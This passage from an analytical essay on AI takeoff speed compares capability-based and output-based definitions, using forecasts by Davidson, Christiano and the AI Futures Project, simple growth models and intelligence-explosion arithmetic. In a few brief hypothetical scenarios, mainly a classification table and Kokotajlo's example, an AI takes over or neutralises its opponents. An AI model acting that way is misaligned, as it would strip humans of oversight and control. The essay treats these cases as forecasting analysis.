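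The definition is still partly economic, because whether automation is profitable depends on wages and the price of computing. Davidson also requires enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the task, so a chip shortage could delay the milestone without making any model less capable.

It is also hard to observe what AI could readily automate. In 2023, Davidson inferred that the share of tasks was under 1%, because estimates of the AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion, while automating 1% of tasks would add around $500 billion a year. But sales reflect adoption, which the definition excludes. The 2026 results are also inconclusive, because freelance projects aren't representative of the world's cognitive work, and a model that falls short of Epoch's standard today might still qualify if a year of reorganisation would make it profitable to use. Takeoff by Davidson's measure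 may therefore have already begun, even though nobody can show that it has.

### Davidson's estimates

Davidson estimated the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" developers need to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can do 20% of them. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In a simple calculation, human investment alone raises effective compute about threefold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. A fuller simulation, in which AI also speeds up its own development, gave five years with his best guesses for the inputs. When he varied the inputs to reflect his uncertainty, the median was three years.

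He then adjusted the results by judgement. Each row below gives his probability that takeoff lasts no longer than the stated number of years.

| Probability | Counting tasks in the whole economy | Counting tasks in AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 10 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 20 years | 25 years |

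The two columns describe the same expected future. Davidson thought AI would automate its own field before the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, he expected it to be able to do more than 20% of AI research, which would already be speeding up progress. Counting from 20% of AI research starts the interval earlier, when progress is slower, and adds two years to the median.

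Davidson called his probabilities "still massively in flux", and they depend heavily on how difficult AGI is to build. In the post about the draft, he gave a 25% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, assuming that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take about 10^36 computing operations. If it took only 10^31, he would raise the chance to 40%. The AI Futures Project notes that computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and that updating his model's inputs moves its AGI forecast from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth in effective compute would also shorten the time from 20% to 100%, so the 2023 estimates may now be too long.

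Davidson guessed that the period Bostrom's definition covers, from AGI to superintelligence, would last less than a year if people did not choose to go slower. His main reason was that the efficiency of algorithms was already doubling about once a year, and AGI would multiply the effort going into improving them more than tenfold. If ten times the effort made progress ten times as fast, efficiency would double about every five weeks. Duplicated work and harder problems would slow progress, but his estimate allows for a much slower rate than that.

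### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the term AGI in its forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out a series of narrower milestones instead.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Automate AI research fully, with judgement about experiments that matches the best human researcher's |
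| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the project's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Do virtually all cognitive tasks at least as well as top human experts |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

These milestones are easier to recognise than human-level intelligence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, and one could ask a company which it would choose. But an Automated Coder needn't be good at law, teaching or even choosing experiments, so a takeoff that starts there starts earlier than Bostrom's. It may also end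 earlier, because twice the gap between a good professional and the best in the field is probably much less than the distance to an intelligence exceeding all humanity's. The forecasters model AI research in some detail but describe their translation from research ability to general ability as very rough.

In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. With his inputs, the model gave 26% and 43%. He set his own estimates higher mainly because the model omits the automation of hardware research, hardware production and the wider economy.

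In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland put his median at two years and his 80th percentile at about ten. He also cautioned that subtracting one median date from another may not give the median time between them. His median dates were 2032 for the Automated Coder and 2035 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, but his median time between the two was about 1.25 years.

Suppose, for example, that the Automated Coder is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2032 or 2034. In each case, there is a two-in-three chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI follows after one year and a one-in-three chance that it takes ten. The median interval is one year. But because of the possible ten-year delays, the median date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is 2035, three years after the median for the Automated Coder. Subtracting one published median date from another can therefore greatly overstate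 a forecaster's median estimate of how long takeoff will last.

Most of the group's later revisions concern when takeoff starts. Between December 2025 and the project's first update of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In their summary of a late-July interview, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give his median for full automation of AI research as the end of 2028.

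The AI Futures Project's model previously let better algorithms take effect at once, but a later update includes the time needed to train a new AI model with them. This makes the estimated takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland and Kokotajlo both still expect a faster takeoff than the model's estimate. A third forecaster on the team stretched a quarter of the simulated takeoffs to at least six months, in case the model had missed other bottlenecks. All these forecasts now assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so takeoff would take longer than forecast if laws or agreements slowed AI down.

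The start date of takeoff depends heavily on assumptions. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from the AI evaluation group METR, criticises the December model for relying on AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Changing one parameter, which governs whether that horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since added two other methods, using AI company revenue and the speedup that AI gives programmers, and all three give similar dates. This agreement offers some reassurance about when takeoff might begin, but little evidence about how long it would last. The METR note also counts takeoff from the Superhuman AI Researcher, so its takeoff would be shorter than Lifland's even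 if both predicted the same events.

### Where the interval starts and how ability is scaled

A model published in November 2026 makes it possible to calculate how much the starting point matters. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts AI ability on an index F, which is 0 at the Automated Coder and 1 at Top-Expert-Dominating AI. At full speed, the index rises according to

dF/dt = θ × 10^F × C(t)

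where C(t) is research capacity and θ is a constant. Research capacity doubles every year, because computing power doubles every six months and Gan assumes that quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research. The factor 10^F makes research ten times as productive at the end of the path as at the beginning. Gan chose θ so that the whole path takes 18 months, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The 18 months is an input to the model, and the acceleration follows from Gan's assumptions, so neither is evidence about how takeoff will go.

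| Index level at which one starts counting | Month reached | Months left until Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Automated Coder) | 0 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 17 | 1 |

On this path, AI takes a year and a half to go from human level to top-expert ability if the Automated Coder counts as human-level AI, but three months if AI reaches human level halfway up the index. Gan's calibration also places three-quarters of the path's danger in those last three months. If that is right, a definition that measures from Top-Expert-Dominating AI to superintelligence leaves out a period in which a great deal could go wrong.

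The halfway point also depends on the scale. If we measure ability by how productive AI makes research, which rises tenfold along Gan's path, the halfway point comes at about month 17 and the second half takes one month. If we instead measure progress by the share of the total research effort completed, the halfway point comes at about month 11 and the second half takes seven months. The systems and their dates are the same in both cases, so the acceleration towards the end of a capability graph may depend heavily on the choice of vertical axis.

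The total of 18 months stays the same under any such change, because both its start and its end are defined by what AI can do. The AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence is less secure, because "twice the gap" is undefined without a choice of scale. Suppose a median professional solves a certain problem in ten hours and the best human solves it in one. If the gap is a ratio, the best human is ten times as fast as the professional, so a superintelligence must be 100 times as fast as the best human and finish in 36 seconds. If the gap is a difference in problems solved per hour, it must finish in about 21 minutes. If the gap is a difference in hours, it must finish in minus 17 hours, which is impossible. Top-Expert-Dominating AI avoids the problem because "at least as good as" requires only a ranking.

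## How growing capability turns into growing output

Economists measure output in dollars, but there is no agreed unit for AI ability. Turning a forecast of ability into a forecast of output therefore requires an assumption about what AI's work is worth. The simplest assumption is that AI systems are extra workers whose output adds to what people already produce.

The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that steady progress in AI could still produce a fast takeoff, as measured by output. It splits the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts out tiny and grows much faster than the rest, it barely affects total output until shortly before it dominates the economy.

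Christiano replied under the post with a calculation that assumes AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The total first doubles within one year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. Over the four years before that, AI output rises from almost nothing to the human level, which roughly doubles the total, and any growth in human output makes it a full doubling. Takeoff is therefore slow by the output definition if AI output grows less than about threefold a year, and fast if it grows more.

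### The threefold threshold

Let human output stay at 1, and let AI output a multiply by g each year. Over one year, the total goes from 1 + a to 1 + ga. It doubles when 1 + ga = 2(1 + a), so the first one-year doubling starts when

a = 1/(g − 2)

Four years earlier, AI output was a/g⁴. The total at least doubled over those four years if 1 + a ≥ 2(1 + a/g⁴). Substituting for a and rearranging gives

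g + 2/g⁴ ≤ 3

Total growth keeps speeding up in this model, so if output doesn't double in the last four years before the one-year doubling, it doesn't double in any earlier four-year period either. The inequality holds for g up to about 2.97. If human output grows by 3% a year, the limit rises to about 3.2.

| Yearly multiple of AI output | AI output when the one-year doubling starts | AI output four years earlier | Total output over those four years | Takeoff by output |
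|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.05 | grows 2.85 times | Slow |
| 3 | 1 | 0.01 | grows 1.98 times | Fast, narrowly |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.00001 | grows 1.13 times | Fast |

The middle row becomes a slow takeoff if human output grows by 3% a year, because total output then grows 2.19 times. In the last row, AI accounts for only a ninth of output when the doubling begins. If people produce $100 trillion a year, AI then contributes $12.5 trillion, up from $1.25 trillion a year earlier and $125 billion the year before that, so anyone watching the national accounts would have very little warning.

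If g is 2 or less, output never doubles within a year. The total always grows more slowly than its fastest-growing part, so at g = 1.9 growth climbs towards 90% a year but stays below it. Christiano's test then doesn't classify the takeoff, even though AI ends up producing nearly everything. The post gets this wrong when it sketches a path on which AI's value doubles every year and world output first doubles within a year in 2033, which can't happen on the additive model.

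Christiano's companion prediction, that world output will double over eight years before it doubles over two, is harder to satisfy. Replacing g with g² in the same algebra gives a limit on g of about 1.7, or 1.9 if human output grows 3% a year. If AI output grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, his main prediction comes true but the companion fails.

These results all depend on how fast AI output is growing in the last few years before the one-year doubling, so today's growth rate is informative only if it lasts until then. They don't depend on how large AI output is now or on when it catches up with human output.

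### When people and AI work better together

Complementarity means that human and AI work are worth more together than apart. Christiano calls it massive today and thinks even a modest amount would slow takeoff significantly. One source of it is task length. If AI does short tasks well but struggles with long projects, people who can plan the projects and connect the pieces become more valuable. Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff unambiguously slow.

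Complementarity between humans and AI slows takeoff because AI starts to raise output earlier. Suppose total output is h + a + 2√(ha), where h is what humans produce alone, a is what AI produces alone, and 2√(ha) is the gain from working together. AI that could produce only 1% as much as people on its own then raises total output by 21%, and the threshold for g rises from 2.97 to about 5.6. The formula is only an illustration, since nobody knows how large the joint gain will be for future systems.

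A commenter under the post thought complementarity between people and AI was low enough to ignore, and said that believing otherwise would make a slow takeoff likely. The commenter's argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the time. If an AI finishes its share of a job in one minute and a person then spends an hour checking it, the check takes up 98% of the time. A company that can do without the check finishes the work about 60 times as fast, so it has a strong reason to remove people, and whatever they added by working with AI disappears. This argument seems right for work where speed is valuable, but weaker where customers want, or the law requires, a person to be responsible.

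Some tasks may also be indispensable. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews an economic model by Aghion and colleagues in which sectors that resist automation hold back growth even when AI has automated nearly everything else. Economists call this a Baumol effect. In the extreme case, production needs every task in fixed proportions. If AI does half of the tasks at no cost and people move to the other half, output can at most double. At 90% automation it can rise tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold.

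That extreme case links Davidson's measure of takeoff directly to Christiano's. Output is 1 divided by the share of tasks that people still do, so it doubles whenever that share halves. If the automated share rises steadily from 0% to 100% over N years, the first one-year doubling starts when two years remain. The remaining share is then 2/N and output has reached N/2, which is at least double its starting level only if N is at least four. Davidson's median of three years from 20% to 100% of tasks corresponds to 3.75 years for the whole range, so takeoff would be narrowly fast by Christiano's measure. Mild complementarity thus spreads growth over more years, but if every task is essential, most of the growth can come at the end.

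### Capital, research and investment

Workers also need buildings and equipment, which take time to build. In a standard model where output is proportional to labour^0.7 × capital^0.3, doubling the workforce with capital fixed raises output by only 62%, and doubling output takes 2.7 times as much labour. If AI adds to labour while capital stays fixed, the threshold for g rises from 2.97 to about 3.7. Christiano expects similar limits to slow AI progress itself, because research needs computers and large training runs as well as researchers, and because researchers duplicate one another's work.

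Capital would not stay fixed for long if investing in it became very profitable. Erdil and Besiroglu modelled an economy that invests part of its output in AI workers and part in other capital. They estimated that hardware to match one human worker would cost about $15,000. This estimate uses a rough guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second and assumes that AI software becomes as efficient as the brain. At that cost, output in the model grows by more than 30% a year if the economy saves at least 20% of its income, as Western countries have often done. Delays of a few years in turning investment into working AI reduce the growth rate only slightly.

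Erdil and Besiroglu call growth above 30% a year "explosive" if output also exceeds its previous peak by that much, which rules out recovery from a crash. They see about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Steady growth of 30% a year doubles output in about 2.6 years, so it would produce the four-year doubling in Christiano's test but never the one-year doubling. People who agree about explosive growth can therefore still disagree about takeoff.

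Growth may also speed itself up, since a richer economy can pay for more research. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this with the equation dY/dt ∝ Y^c, where Y is output and c is above 1. Each doubling then takes 1/2^(c−1) as long as the one before, so a one-year doubling can follow a doubling of more than four years only if c is above 3. They use an estimate by Bloom and colleagues of how much harder new ideas become to find, which implies that c is at most about 1.3. Each doubling would then take at least four-fifths as long as the last, and the economy would complete a four-year doubling well before a one-year doubling began. The feedback between output and research in the wider economy is therefore unlikely to make takeoff fast by output. If takeoff is fast, the likelier cause is a sudden change in the years when AI first becomes able to replace people.

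AI research itself could cause such a change. Few people work on AI, but most AI systems might, partly because software can move between jobs more easily than people can. Christiano pointed out that if half of all AI labour went into AI research, progress would speed up when AI was doing the work of millions of people, rather than billions. If this happens when AI output is a thousandth of human output, and g jumps from 3 to 10, the first one-year doubling starts about two years later, after total output has risen by an eighth. Wages in AI research are perhaps 10 to 100 times typical wages, so this work would show up in output sooner than a headcount suggests, but Christiano doubted that the higher wages would make up the difference.

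Investment could make either a slow or a fast takeoff more likely. Spending has driven much of AI's recent growth, and it can't keep multiplying indefinitely. If an industry spending $300 billion a year tripled its spending annually, it would be spending $8 trillion after three years. If transformative AI arrives after investment has levelled off, growth would be slower, which favours a slow takeoff. But an additional AI system currently earns much less than it would if it could do a worker's job. As AI systems approach that point, both the number of chips and the value of each one rise, which gives investors reason to spend even more. AI output would then accelerate just before the one-year doubling, which favours a fast takeoff.

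### Christiano's revised odds and the question of revenue

When he wrote *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a 30% chance that takeoff would be fast by his test. In his reply under the post, he raised this to 40–50%, though his probability for something like Yudkowsky's sudden leap had fallen below 10%. Nearly all of the 40–50% was in worlds close to the boundary, where AI output grows slightly too fast for a four-year doubling to come first.

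Whether a takeoff counts as fast depends partly on how one values research. Christiano thought takeoff would probably be fast by some reasonable measures of output and slow by others. He imagined alien accountants who value each year's work by everything it will eventually lead to, and so credit AI research with its later benefits from the start. He thought a fast takeoff was fairly unlikely by their measure.

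He thought the biggest question was how much revenue general AI systems would earn before becoming transformative. If revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year, a slow takeoff, measured by output, is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer depends on whether one counts the value investors place on AI's future. He guessed that revenue was then in the billions and growing two- to fourfold a year, a range that contains the threshold. The post's writer had found it hard to picture AI showing up in GDP well before superintelligence. According to one reply, it is extremely easy to imagine AI adding trillions of dollars first, either by listing enough applications or by extending the growth rates of the day for five to ten years.

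Christiano has also used AI revenue as evidence to compare the two views. Suppose someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks AI revenue will peak somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion before the decisive system arrives, with equal probability for each of the six factors of ten in that range. When revenue reaches $1 billion, two of the six are ruled out, and the odds should shift towards a slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion, four are ruled out, and the total shift is a factor of 3.

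One critic objected that a belief in fast takeoff does not imply any such distribution, just as conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. The critic expected the decisive AI to differ in kind from language models, so sales of language models would be little evidence about it. Christiano replied that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff also predicts that earlier systems won't transform the world, and so must expect their impact to stop somewhere. That seems correct, but how much sales should change someone's view depends on where they expected the impact to stop. Someone who always thought that ordinary AI would become as big as the internet learns little from the first $100 billion in sales.

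Korinek and McKelvey's estimates show that the additive model's results depend heavily on how AI output is measured. In money terms, US AI production was about $250 billion in 2025, under 1% of the country's output, and its growth of 145% makes g about 2.45. If g stayed there, the model would have US output triple in the four years before its first one-year doubling starts in 2031, which would be a slow takeoff by the output definition. With their quality-adjusted figures, the model would have the economy doubling several times by now. That hasn't happened, because people don't value a thousand times as much AI text as if it were a thousand times as much work.

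Few businesses keep growing at 145% a year. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* calls Anthropic's revenue growth unprecedented and quotes an analyst who could find no software company to compare with OpenAI at more than $4 billion of annual revenue. The analyst instead looked at smaller firms, whose growth rates typically fall by a third to a half each time their revenue doubles. If total AI production started at $250 billion with 145% growth and slowed at the same rate, it would be growing by only 18% to 43% a year when it reached $2 trillion. Output would then never double within a year. Leading AI companies have grown much faster than this pattern predicts, but they would have to keep doing so through several more tenfold increases.

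Revenue is also a rough stand-in for AI output, because it depends on who sells to whom. If a software firm pays an AI developer, which pays a cloud company for computing, adding up their revenues counts some of the same work twice. If the three merged, their total revenue would fall even though they did the same work. Christiano suggested that cost might be a more reliable measure, especially if technology companies use much of their AI internally. Competition could also keep revenue small while AI replaced a great deal of human work, since an AI that does a $100,000 job may sell for $1,000 if a rival offers the same service.

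### Deployment lag

In the additive model, AI raises output as soon as it can do the work. The model therefore leaves out deployment lag, the delay between when AI can do the work and when enough organisations use it to change output.

A constant lag between AI ability and AI output makes no difference to Christiano's test. A three-year lag, for example, moves the output curve three years later without changing its shape. But a large amount of unused ability builds up. If ability triples every year, a three-year lag means that existing systems could produce 27 times as much as AI currently contributes.

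A change in the lag can reverse the conclusion. If the lag shrinks from three years to zero within one year, the economy absorbs four years of progress in that year. AI output then rises 81-fold at g = 3, and 16-fold even at g = 2, where the basic model never produces a one-year doubling. The lag might shrink this way if AI could install itself, for example by rewriting a company's software and redesigning its procedures. It might instead lengthen as AI spreads from software firms to hospitals and courts, and output would then grow more slowly than ability. Christiano expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so that companies can use each generation before a substantially better one appears.

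History mostly suggests that output lags well behind capability. DeLong (2025), in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* (MAMLM stands for modern advanced machine-learning models), argues that the most transformative inventions, from steam to silicon, have rarely brought their benefits as soon as expected. He expects AI to raise productivity unevenly, through many small changes that accumulate.

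A general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses across most of the economy, can lower measured productivity at first. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its operations around AI, and for two years its output drops from $10 million to $9 million. Statisticians record a 10% fall in output per worker because they generally don't count the redesign as output. In the third year the ten return to their usual jobs, everyone produces 30% more, and output rises to $13 million. Measured output has slumped and then risen 44% in a year, although the firm was making progress throughout. If many firms reorganised at the same time, a gradual change could look abrupt in world output.

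Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, expects the slowest parts of the economy to set the pace. A large part of American GDP comes from sectors that are inefficient and often run or subsidised by government, and he doubts they will adopt AI quickly or use it well. These sectors also tend to take up a growing share of the economy, an effect called cost disease. As productivity rises elsewhere, wages rise too, so schools and hospitals must pay more for the same work.

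Suppose the sectors that make full use of AI double their output every year, the others don't grow, and the fast-growing sectors receive 60% of all spending. Total output then grows by about 52% a year. If AI makes the fast-growing sectors' products so cheap that their share of spending falls to 30%, total growth drops to about 23%, even though those sectors still double their output every year. If Cowen is right, AI could keep improving very quickly without producing a one-year doubling of total output. His argument is weaker for AI that can run a competing school or clinic by itself, unless the law protects the existing ones. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that this would generally require lasting coordination between countries, each of which would have a strong incentive to go ahead.

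## Cases in which the two definitions give different verdicts

In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff and argues that either can be fast while the other is slow, although a fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely. Capability takeoff concerns how quickly AI systems improve as they collectively approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff concerns how long AI takes to go from a significant effect on the world to a transformative one. For the economy, Davidson takes "significant" to mean adding about $5 trillion a year to world output. "Transformative" means a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, such as a tenfold rise in the growth rate.

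Bostrom defines takeoff speed by AI's capability, and Christiano by its effect on the economy. Sorting futures by both definitions requires a cutoff for capability. Bostrom's bands put almost every current forecast under "moderate", so here takeoff counts as fast by capability if AI gets from AGI to superintelligence within a year, and slow if it takes longer. The output test needs a third column for futures in which world output never doubles within a year.

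| | Slow by output | Fast by output | No one-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast by capability | An AI company automates its own research, but other industries take a decade to adopt AI | The company deploys superhuman AI widely soon after building it | An AI takes over while output is still on trend |
| Slow by capability | AI improves and spreads over several years | Barriers keep AI out of the economy, then fall within a year | AI slowly becomes superhuman and spreads over decades |

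### Superhuman AI in a slowly changing economy

Suppose that in January 2030 an AI company has AGI and uses nearly all of it for AI research. By September it has superintelligence. World output grows by 3% that year and 4% the next, because hospitals, builders and governments are still working out what they may use and who is liable for mistakes. Growth then rises to 7%, 12%, 18%, 22% and 25%, so output doubles over the four years to the end of 2036. It first doubles within one year in 2040. Takeoff is fast by the capability definition, because superintelligence follows AGI within months, but slow by the output definition, because output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Anyone using the output definition has to wait at least six years after superintelligence to classify the takeoff.

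High running costs could have the same effect as slow adoption. Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a government that takes over the major computing centres and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. A 2,000-hour working year would cost $20 million, so a firm would not replace a $100,000 employee until the price had fallen 200-fold. In his scenario, the AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents almost at once, but world output still doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year.

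### How AI research could speed itself up

The eight-month figure in the first story assumes something like a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves AI while computing hardware and human staff stay fixed. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets out the conditions for one. In his model, AI research consists of many tasks that must all be done, and AI progress helps by raising capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing does on the tasks AI can do, and doing them better also counts as higher efficiency.

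Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and the company has unlimited computing, people still have to do the rest, which limits total research to

1,000 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, AI that can do half the tasks allows at most the work of about 5,900 researchers. At 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370,000. But if the company has only enough chips for AI to do the work of 1,000 researchers, the total cannot exceed 2,000, even at 90%. The same chips then have to cover more tasks. Capability therefore raises the limit, and efficiency supplies the extra workers needed to reach it.

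Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Tadepalli allows for this by asking how many times efficiency and the limit set by capability each double when cumulative research effort doubles. He calls these numbers returns, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. If either is below 1, each round of progress yields less than the next round requires.

For efficiency, he estimates that AI's output per unit of computing has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second gives returns of 1.07. For capability, he starts from METR's finding that the time horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He credits 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about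 60% of the work that only people could do before, which gives returns of 3.45. He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates.

| | Central estimate | Median simulation | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

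An explosion happens in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it has the lower returns in 80% of simulations. Efficiency growth is also the least certain input, with published estimates ranging from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

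An explosion in this sense can be very gradual. With returns of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually speeds up progress by only about 5%, so ten doublings speed it up by roughly 60%. With returns of 0.99, ten doublings slow it by about 7%. Returns just above and just below 1 produce similar paths for a long time, although the outcomes eventually differ, as they do in the nuclear chain reaction to which Yudkowsky once compared self-improvement. There, multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to completely different outcomes. At the top of the interval, with returns of 2.21, each doubling of research more than doubles the rate of progress. Whether takeoff is fast by capability therefore depends on how far above 1 the returns are, which can't be determined from the data.

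The model also leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments, which could be one of the biggest bottlenecks. Two other simplifications push its results in the opposite direction. It assumes that AI never automates research completely, and it treats AI with better research judgement than any human as merely more efficient.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that models based on efficiency alone describe an "efficiency explosion" and leave the growth of intelligence unexplained. He also highlights generation time, the time one AI system takes to produce its successor. Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Then infinitely many generations fit into a year, and ability can grow without limit. But if training and testing always take at least a month, the pace can't exceed twelve generations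 a year. If superintelligence is five generations away, reaching it then takes at least five months, regardless of how capable the AI researchers are.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models.

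These percentages can't be used as α in Tadepalli's model, because staff choose which tasks to give the agents and the 46% covers only one range of task lengths. The weak result is still suggestive, because OpenAI's agents do worst at work on the code that serves models, which helps determine how efficiently they run.

Another sign comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss, and METR then analysed the figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

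The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model from around March 2026 put two years of delayed research into use at once. If so, the company was partly catching up. The average rate over the six fast months and the two years before them is about 0.05 a year, still more than twice the old rate. Some of the remaining increase may come from computing power that OpenAI had accumulated but not yet used for pretraining.

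Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). The 2026 acceleration raises the opposite problem, because it appears in the loss figures but not in two broad indices of capability. METR suggests that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The sevenfold speedup is therefore weaker evidence of a fast takeoff, as measured by capability, than it first appears.

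None of this needs to change world output. A software intelligence explosion by definition uses the same chips and staff, so national accounts, which usually value in-house research at cost, might record no change. Spending on research agents is also tiny relative to the world economy. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. At the median rate, 10,000 researchers would use about $6 billion of AI a year, or 0.003% of world output.

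Output grows noticeably only when AI is used outside the laboratory, and that use requires machines and buildings. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited AI thinking raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay the same. A superintelligence would improve the technology, but people or robots would still have to build it.

### Barriers that fall within a year

A takeoff can also be slow by capability and fast by output. Suppose AI reaches human level in 2036 and superintelligence in 2050, and the value of what it could produce doubles every two years. By 2045, AI could produce twice as much as people do, but the world economy is still growing at its usual rate because laws reserve nearly all jobs for people. Governments then repeal the laws, firms put AI to work within the year, and world output triples. No four-year doubling came first, so takeoff is fast by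 output, even though AI takes 14 years to get from human level to superintelligence.

That verdict was due entirely to the laws. Without them, AI output would have grown by about 41% a year, and in the additive model total output would never have doubled within a year. If governments had instead removed the restrictions in five equal annual steps, growth would have peaked at about 63%, and output would have doubled within four years but not within one.

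The main difficulty with this scenario is that somebody has to pay for the idle capacity. Investors would be unlikely to build enough chips and robots to do twice the work of humanity if nobody could legally use them. If computers were added but no new factories were built, tripling output would come close to the fourfold limit in Davidson's model. The scenario is more plausible if AI companies can use the chips for research or something else in the meantime, and if the robots already work in a few places that allow them.

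Davidson describes a version in which the deployment lag shortens as AI improves, so several years of progress reach the economy together without any repeal.

In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused, or were unable, to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day started doing so. He expected a gradual takeoff because he thought people would use each system about as soon as it became useful.

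Kokotajlo's scenario of this kind depends on new technology taking several years to deploy. Companies invent useful robots and self-driving vehicles, but these spread so slowly that economic growth stays at 3%. Weaker AI is already very profitable, several groups are competing, and there have been many alarming incidents, so most people can see that something enormous is coming. Then somebody builds AGI, which sharply accelerates research. By the time the older robots are widespread enough to raise growth, far more advanced technology exists, and growth goes from 3% to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between.

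Kokotajlo calls this takeoff slow because the world has years of warning and many competing developers. But AI goes from human level to far beyond it quite quickly in his scenario, so the takeoff might well be fast by Bostrom's definition. It would probably be slow by Davidson's, which measures the time AI takes to go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% and so includes the years in which weaker AI was improving. Whether the output and capability definitions give different results here therefore depends on when one starts measuring capability.

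### Paths on which the verdicts agree

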